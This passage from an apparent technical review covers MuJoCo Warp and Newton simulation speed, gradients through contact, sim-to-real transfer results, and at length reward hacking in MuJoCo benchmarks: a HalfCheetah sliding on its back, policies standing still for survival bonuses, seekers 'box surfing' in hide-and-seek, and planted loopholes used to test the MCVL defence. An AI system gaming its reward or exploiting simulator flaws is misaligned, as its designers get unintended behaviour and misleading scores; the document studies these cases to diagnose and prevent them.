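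MuJoCo Warp is the main solver in Newton, a larger engine that Disney Research, Google DeepMind and NVIDIA developed and contributed to the Linux Foundation in 2025. Version 1.0 followed in March 2026. Newton's other solvers simulate cables, cloth, sand-like materials and mechanisms whose parts form closed loops. The solvers can exchange forces, so a robot arm in MuJoCo Warp can bend a cable that another solver simulates.

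Newton also has its own collision detection, which the robotics company Skild AI uses instead of MuJoCo Warp's to train robots that assemble computer racks. So a policy trained in Newton was not necessarily trained on MuJoCo's contacts.

### What the speed figures mean

The largest figures come from a vendor, NVIDIA. Its *Newton Adds Contact-Rich Manipulation and Locomotion Capabilities for Industrial Robotics* reports that MuJoCo Warp runs 252 times as fast as MJX for locomotion and 475 times as fast for manipulation on an RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell processor, but it doesn't name the scenes. MuJoCo's documentation lists 3.35 million steps per second for MuJoCo Warp simulating a humanoid, but doesn't name the processor. Al-Hafez and colleagues report up to 730,000 steps per second for their own tasks on one consumer graphics card.

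These figures are hard to compare because a "step" can mean different things. One control step in *BiGym 2.0* contains 20 physics steps, so its 360 to 550 control steps per second correspond to 7,200 to 11,000 physics steps. Some figures also include the time spent on learning. On one A100 with MJX, Playground's full training loop ran at 417,000 steps per second for a four-legged robot on flat ground, 201,000 for the hopper and 76,000 for a hand turning a cube, a task with many contacts.

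Faster physics shortens training substantially only when physics takes up much of the training time. When Zakka and colleagues trained a robot arm to pick up a block using camera images, physics took about 24% of the training time on an RTX 4090 and updating the neural networks took 57%, so faster physics could have saved at most about a quarter of the time. The gain is large in some other projects. *MIMIC-MJX* (2025), which trains simulated animals to imitate recorded movements, reports that its throughput for a fruit fly is up to 40 times that of an earlier CPU-based system.

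Parallel hardware can also make results harder to repeat. Its threads may add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding, and collisions magnify the difference. *GPUSimBench* (Zhang, Yuan et al., 2026) tested seven simulators, including MJX and MuJoCo Warp. Results differed considerably between runs, and between copies within a run, even from identical starting conditions. The paper also compared 16 real trials of a steel ball rolling into a stack of 27 cubes with 16 simulated copies. When simulated cubes were matched to real ones as closely as possible, MJX's final positions were off by 3.97 cm on average, the second-best result after the simulator ManiSkill's 2.52 cm.

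### Derivatives through contact

JAX can differentiate the programs it runs, so MJX-JAX can calculate how an outcome would change with each motor command. One second of hopping has 500 updates with three torques each. A single backward pass gives the effect of each of the 1,500 torques on where the leg lands, while estimating these effects by trial and error would take many hops. The same method can calculate how the motion depends on a mass or a friction coefficient, which helps in fitting a model to a real robot.

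However, a derivative only describes the effect of very small changes, and that effect can change abruptly at contact. For the ball with the 0.02-second time constant in the previous section, each extra millimetre of overlap adds 2.5 metres per second squared of upward acceleration, but lowering the ball slightly while it is still above the floor adds none. Similarly, if a robot's foot is just above a pedal, the derivative of the pedal's motion with respect to the foot's height is zero, which gives the optimizer no information that pressing further down would help.

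Making the contact harder enlarges the jump. With a time constant of 0.004 seconds, a millimetre of overlap adds 62.5 metres per second squared, 25 times as much. Softer contacts give smoother derivatives but make the physics less realistic. Errors can also build up over time. If every update magnified a small change by 10% (an invented figure), 100 updates would magnify it almost 14,000 times.

Derivatives are most likely to help with short, smooth motions and with fitting a few unknown parameters. NVIDIA's *Announcing Newton, an Open-Source Physics Engine for Robotics Simulation* promotes them for optimizing a system's parameters, although MuJoCo Warp, Newton's main solver, doesn't provide them yet. MuJoCo's documentation states only that MJX-JAX "roughly supports gradients".

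Researchers have mostly not used simulator derivatives for walking and grasping. MJX, Playground's original simulator, could calculate them, but Playground's developers trained policies with learning algorithms that don't differentiate the physics, and later moved the project to an engine that has no derivatives. This suggests that they have valued throughput more than derivatives, but it doesn't measure how good MJX's derivatives are.

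### From simulation to real robots

A simulated robot never matches the real one exactly. Domain randomization deals with this by giving each simulated copy slightly different physics. One robot might have a slippery floor and a heavy load, and another a rough floor and a badly calibrated knee. A policy that works on all of them has a better chance of working on the real robot, if the real robot's properties fall within the randomized range.

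Batching makes it efficient to randomize properties across simulations, because each world can have its own values. In *mjlab*, a training framework built on MuJoCo Warp, all worlds share one set of values until the user randomizes a property, and then only that property gets a separate value for each world (Zakka, Liao and colleagues, 2026).

Randomization covers only the differences that the designer thinks of. For example, varying friction and mass does not correct a contact that is too soft in every copy of the simulation. Designers can also measure the robot more carefully. *Too Much of a Good Thing* (2026) credits extensive measurement and fitting for reliable transfer from a MuJoCo model to a robot with closed-loop joints.

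Playground provides the most detailed results. Its policies ran on six robots without any further training on the hardware:

| Task | Robot | Real trials | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Walking on command | Go1 (four-legged), three humanoids | no count given | shown on video |
| Pushing a yoga block to a target pose | Franka arm | 35 | 85.7% success |
| Turning a cube in the hand | LEAP hand | 10 | median of 3.5 turns before failure |
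| Picking up a block using a camera | Franka arm | 12 | 100% success |

For the walking tasks, the researchers randomized sensor noise, centres of mass, joint calibration, ground friction and load. The first stage of training took less than 5 minutes for the Go1 and less than 30 for each humanoid, on two RTX 4090 cards. The Go1 walked on grass and concrete and recovered from a kick. The researchers didn't report trial counts, so we don't know how often the robots fell.

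In the yoga block task, an attempt succeeded if the block ended within 3 cm and 10 degrees of the target. The median position error was 1.95 cm but the mean was 5.28 cm, because a few attempts ended far from the target. The researchers had to penalize high torques because early policies pushed so hard that the real arm stopped itself.

The hand's results varied even more, from one turn to 27. The cube often got stuck between the fingers and the palm. The real test was also more lenient, with a success threshold of 23 degrees from the target instead of the 6 used in simulation.

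The policy picked up the block in all 12 trials, but the task was narrow. The gripper moved only in a vertical plane, and the block always started within a 20 cm range. With so few trials, a policy that fails one time in ten would still get a perfect score about 28% of the time. In training, the researchers delayed the gripper by up to a quarter of a second, which taught the policy to grasp cautiously, and they found this important for transfer. But all these policies were trained with some randomization, so we can't tell from these trials how much of the success was due to the randomization.

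The demonstrations from 2026 are more ambitious but come with fewer measurements. Al-Hafez and colleagues trained a policy in MuJoCo Warp that guided a real humanoid, the AgiBot X2 Ultra, through a 43-second whole-body motion. In the pedal-bin task that Rao describes, Gemini 4 Argon practised balancing Spot on three legs in MuJoCo. The real robot then stepped on the pedal and dropped a can into the bin. The evidence is a video, and the model was also prompted to use two helper agents to check the positions of the foot and hand before acting, so it is unclear how much the practice in MuJoCo contributed.

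*SO-101 Bench* (2026) measured the gap between simulation and reality directly by running the same episodes in both with a low-cost robot arm, though not as a test of MuJoCo. Every policy succeeded more often in simulation, by 9 to 31 percentage points. One policy put an object into a bin in all nine simulated attempts but in only three of nine real ones. The real bin was much lighter than the simulated one and easier to knock out of place, which largely explained the low real success rates on such tasks. Comparisons between policies still held on the real arm.

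## Reward hacking in MuJoCo locomotion tasks

A gap between simulation and reality is only one reason why a policy can score well without doing what its designer wanted. Three different problems can look much the same on video:

- In reward hacking, the formula gives a high score to behaviour that the designer did not intend. The motion itself can be perfectly realistic.
- In simulator exploitation, the score depends on motion that the simulator allows and the real world does not.
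- In a poor local optimum, training has stopped at a bad solution even though a better one would score more. Small changes to the policy all lower the score, so the learning algorithm stays where it is.

A useful way to distinguish reward hacking from a training failure is to check whether the intended behaviour would have scored higher. If so, the reward function already favours it, and training failed to find it. Irpan (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, reserves "reward hacking" for clever solutions that earn more than the intended one, and he considers poor local optima much more common. The term is also used more broadly for any high score that an agent earns in an unintended way.

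### What the formulas reward

The Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah* page gives the reward for each step as forward speed minus a penalty for large motor commands:

$$r = \frac{\Delta x}{\Delta t} - 0.1\sum_{i=1}^{6} a_i^2$$

Here $\Delta x$ is the distance covered in one step, $\Delta t$ is 0.05 seconds, and each of the six commands $a_i$ lies between −1 and 1. With all six motors at full command, the penalty is 0.6. A HalfCheetah that slides on its back at 3 metres per second then earns 3 − 0.6 = 2.4 per step, or 2,400 over a full episode of 1,000 steps. No term depends on posture, and the episode never ends early, so lying upside down doesn't itself reduce the reward. But running at 8 metres per second with the same commands would earn more, at 7.4 per step.

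Unlike HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d give the robot a survival bonus for every step in a healthy posture and end the episode when it leaves that posture. The numbers for Hopper come from the Farama Foundation's *Hopper* page, and the foundation lists the same bonus and penalty for Walker2d.

| Task | Bonus per step | Weight of the command penalty | What ends the episode early |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
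| HalfCheetah | none | 0.1 | nothing |
| Hopper | 1 | 0.001 | torso at or below 0.7 m, or tilted by 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) |
| Walker2d | 1 | 0.001 | torso outside 0.8 to 2 m, or tilted by 1 radian (about 57 degrees) |

A Hopper therefore can't benefit from sliding on its back, but it can earn almost 1,000 points over a full episode by standing still. Suppose an early policy throws the leg forwards at 2 metres per second, earning 3 points per step, and the leg falls after 100 steps. That attempt earns about 300 points. The leg would have to keep moving for more than 333 steps to earn more than it would by standing still. Walker2d has the same incentive, although the Farama Foundation's posture limits let it lean much further.

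Errors in the reward code can also affect training. Before version 5, Hopper received its health bonus even on unhealthy steps. With the termination rule on, this affects only the last step of an episode, but the Farama Foundation reports that fixing such errors made learning faster. Version 5 also fixed a contact penalty that had always come out as 0 and so had never lowered the reward for hard impacts.

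### Robots that slide, stand still or flail

Irpan's video of HalfCheetah shows the robot moving forward on its back. His best guess is that random exploration first led the policy to fall forward, which earned more reward than standing still. The policy then learned to do a backflip with one burst of force, which earned slightly more. Once the robot was reliably landing on its back, pushing itself along from there was easier to learn than getting up and running.

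Irpan calls this a poor local optimum. It is also reward hacking under the broader definition, since the formula rewards the slide and its designer wanted a running gait. Irpan's label is more informative because it explains why training might find a better solution under the same formula.

Exploration makes a large difference to HalfCheetah scores. In *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026), an automated search over training settings raised the score from 3,512 to 7,622. The last increase, from 6,242, came from more exploration at the start and a wider spread of motor commands. Many other changes left the score at roughly 1,700 to 1,900. The simulated cheetah would earn that much by moving at about 2 metres per second, whether it was on its feet or on its back.

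In *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) encountered a problem with the survival bonus. They trained linear policies, in which each motor command is a weighted sum of the sensor readings. Hopper has 11 readings and three motors, so its policy has 33 weights. Their algorithm tries random changes to the weights, along with the opposite of each change, and moves the weights towards whichever scored better.

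On Humanoid, the bonus is 5 per step, so standing still for 1,000 steps earns almost 5,000, and falling forward at the end can push the score above that. Earlier papers had used thresholds of 2,500 and 5,280 to measure how quickly an algorithm learned the task. Mania and colleagues considered such thresholds meaningless for locomotion and used 6,000. They had to subtract the bonus during training because otherwise their algorithm found policies that stood still for the whole episode. Their best Humanoid policies averaged over 11,500, so standing still was, as they had suspected, only a local optimum. They think the bonus was probably meant for policies that choose commands randomly, which keep moving anyway.

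Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, saw much the same on Hopper with the learning algorithm DDPG. They also describe a local optimum in Swimmer, a task in which a jointed body moves through a fluid. The body curls up and flails instead of swimming, but still scores about 130. Mania and colleagues used a Swimmer threshold of 128.25 in one comparison, so a flailing policy could have passed it. Their own policies reached 361, which suggests that much better solutions exist.

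Some of the linear Humanoid policies hopped on one leg, walked backwards or moved in a swirl. These gaits appeared in runs that learned slowly, and Mania and colleagues treat them as local optima too. This is correct if an ordinary walk would have scored higher. Otherwise, the gaits are reward hacking in the broad sense, because the formula rewards forward travel and staying upright but gives nothing extra for a normal gait.

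### When the physics is the loophole

Recht is harsher in *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (2018), writing that the benchmarks seem "more about taking advantage of simulation approximations in MuJoCo" than about learning reasonable policies for walking. If he is right, the odd gaits are a result of policies exploiting the simulator.

The evidence that these policies exploit inaccuracies in the simulated physics is weak. Real people can hop on one leg or walk backwards, and a policy with few weights can succeed in accurate physics too. Showing exploitation would require running the same policy under more accurate physics and seeing its score fall. Transfer to a real robot is another check, but it isn't available here. The Farama Foundation describes these bodies as designs from around 2012 that are unrealistic compared with actual robots.

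*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider et al., 2019) provides a clearer case, although its task was hide-and-seek rather than locomotion. Spherical agents could move around a MuJoCo world and grab boxes and ramps or lock them in place. The hiders earned 1 point when none of them was visible and lost 1 if any was visible, and the seekers received the opposite reward.

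The hiders first learned to build shelters, and the seekers learned to use ramps to climb in. The hiders then locked the ramps at the edge of the play area. The researchers expected the contest to end there, but after 380 million games, the seekers were bringing a box to a locked ramp, climbing from the ramp onto the box, and riding the box to the shelter. The hiders eventually responded by locking every box before building.

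Box surfing worked because an agent could apply a force to itself even when it wasn't on the ground, and a box it was holding moved with it. A person standing on a box can't drive it steadily across the floor without pushing against something else. The seekers did find the hiders, so the reward measured what it was supposed to. This makes box surfing simulator exploitation, but only if "simulator" includes the task the researchers built on top of MuJoCo. The loophole was in their rule for how agents move, so even a flawless contact solver wouldn't have closed it.

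The researchers' own account of the project, published by OpenAI, warns that agents quite often exploit either the environment or the physics engine in unintended ways. Packt Hub describes several other examples from the same project:

- Hiders abused the contact physics to remove ramps from the play area. This is simulator exploitation in the narrow sense.
- Seekers ran at a wall with a ramp at the right angle and launched themselves upward. This probably belongs in the same category, though a real ramp can also throw someone into the air.
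- In rare cases, hiders took a box and kept running, if the reward had no penalty for leaving the play area. Nothing about this is physically impossible, so it is plain reward hacking. Baker and colleagues used a penalty of 10 for agents that strayed too far.

Another possible case comes from Zhang, Rajan and colleagues (2021), in *On the Importance of Hyperparameter Optimization for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. They used automated methods to tune PETS, an algorithm that learns to predict a robot's motion and plans with those predictions. According to AIhub's *The importance of hyperparameter optimization for model based reinforcement learning* (2021), the tuned algorithm "literally breaks Mujoco". About 40 simulated seconds into a run, MuJoCo logged an invalid or huge acceleration and a warning that the simulation was unstable.

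The warning proves only that the simulation failed, not that the agent exploited the simulator. The agent may have earned its score through impossible motion, or it may have moved realistically until one violent impact ended the run.

### How much a high score shows

Scores also depend on the random seed, a number that determines the random choices in a training run, such as the policy's initial weights. Henderson and colleagues ran TRPO, another standard algorithm, on HalfCheetah ten times, changing only the seed. They then averaged the runs in two groups of five. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a statistical test of the difference between them gave $p = 0.0016$.

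That p-value shouldn't be read too literally, because ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, and neighbouring points on a learning curve aren't independent. But the example shows how easily an average of five runs can mislead. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) reports that every deep reinforcement learning paper Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five seeds or fewer. *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017) notes that several known codebases include a search for the best seed.

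Scores also depend on the implementation of the algorithm. Henderson and colleagues ran three implementations of TRPO on HalfCheetah with the same network size and got average scores of 1,939, 834 and 205. The imagined robot sliding on its back at 3 metres per second would score 2,400, more than any of these averages.

Mania and colleagues could run 100 seeds per task because their method needed so little compute. It succeeded about 70% of the time on most tasks but only 20% of the time on Walker2d. More seeds give a better estimate of the score but can't reveal what the robot is doing, so Henderson and colleagues recommend showing the learned behaviour as well as the scores.

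### Changing the reward, the rules or the physics

The obvious remedy for the upside-down HalfCheetah is a bonus for staying upright, but the bonus has to be large enough. Suppose a clumsy upright run reaches 1.5 metres per second at full command. Under the present formula, that run earns 0.9 per step and the upside-down slide earns 2.4, so the bonus would have to exceed 1.5 per step to make running upright the better option.

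| Upright bonus | Sliding on its back | Standing still | Clumsy run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.4 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 2.4 | 1 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 2 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 5 | 5.9 |

A bonus of 1 is too small to make the run worthwhile, while a bonus of 2 puts the three behaviours in a sensible order. With a bonus of 5, as on Humanoid, standing still earns 85% of what the run does, and a robot that risks a fall by trying to run may do worse than one that never moves. Having a language model write the formula doesn't remove this problem, so someone still has to check which behaviour the weights reward and watch the trained robot.

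A termination rule removes the reward for sliding, but without a survival bonus it can give the agent a reason to fall. A HalfCheetah that thrashes in place with every action at its limit loses 0.6 per step, and ending the episode would stop the loss. Termination rules also exclude behaviour that someone may want. Hopper's rule, for example, prevents backflips by requiring the torso to stay within 11 degrees of vertical.

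More accurate physics prevents only the reward hacks that exploit errors in the simulation. It might have prevented the ramp exploits, but it wouldn't stop a robot from sliding on its back, since a real robot can do that too. The researchers could have prevented box surfing in the same engine by letting agents push themselves only while they touched the ground.

### Learning the reward from people

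For some behaviours, people can recognize success but can't easily write a formula for it. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained a neural network to supply the reward instead. Three processes run at the same time:

1. The policy controls the simulated robot, and a standard learning algorithm adjusts it to collect more of the predicted reward.
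2. A person watches pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and chooses the better one.
3. The reward network learns to predict those choices.

If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the predicted rewards added up over each clip, the probability that the person prefers the first is

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}}.$$

A 1-point lead corresponds to a 73% chance of being preferred, and a 3-point lead to a 95% chance. The researchers also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, so that a few mistakes wouldn't distort the reward too much.

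Hopper learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, from about 900 human comparisons, which took less than an hour. HalfCheetah learned to move forward on one leg from 800. The researchers gave this feedback themselves, and the evidence is video because they had no formula for scoring the behaviour. On the standard robotics tasks, training with 700 human comparisons worked about as well as training on the true reward, though with only one run per task.

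Human judgement sometimes worked better than the built-in reward. For Ant, the researchers asked people to prefer clips in which the robot was "standing upright", which worked better than the built-in reward's simple posture bonus.

The method can only capture what people see, and motor torques aren't visible in a video, so Christiano and colleagues removed the torque penalties from these tasks. They also replaced the termination rules with penalties that the agent had to learn about, because ending an episode when the agent falls already reveals part of the task.

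A learned reward can also have loopholes. When the researchers collected all the comparisons of clips at the beginning of training, the network learned only part of the true reward, and maximizing that part could lead to bizarre behaviour. Their example is from an Atari game, but the MuJoCo experiments included the same test. As the policy improves, it reaches situations that nobody has judged yet, so people have to keep comparing clips throughout training.

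Later work made harder behaviours possible. *Preference Transformer* (2023) taught Hopper a double backflip from 300 comparisons. A reward based only on the present moment failed because it didn't account for how many times the robot had already turned. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), users compared groups of clips, so one judgement produced many preferences. A double backflip took 1,032 preferences and 34 minutes, and Walker learned to do the splits from 616 preferences in 40 minutes. These results show what people can teach, but they don't measure how often a learned reward gets hacked.

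### Planting a loophole on purpose

Measuring reward hacking requires a known loophole and a second score that the agent never receives. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) sets up continuous-control tasks this way. In Reacher, a two-part arm has to touch a target. The researchers added a bonus of 50 for keeping the tip of the arm inside a small fixed region for 15 steps in a row, wherever the target was. TD3, a common learning algorithm, consistently discovered the loophole once a target happened to fall inside that region.

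In another experiment, a running robot had a faulty speed sensor. The hard impacts of a violent gait overload the accelerometer, which inflates the measured speed used to calculate the reward. TD3 trained on the faulty reading did worse on the true reward than TD3 trained without the fault. The reward formula would be fine if its input were correct, so adding terms for good behaviour might not be enough.

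The proposed defence, MCVL, has the agent predict how it would behave with and without each learning update, and reject the update if the result would be worse by its current value estimate. The method needs an estimate that the loophole has not already corrupted. In these tasks random motion rarely triggers the loophole, so ordinary early training was enough. An agent that could stumble on the loophole in its first few episodes would first need training in a safe version of the task, which someone could build only if they knew enough about the loophole.
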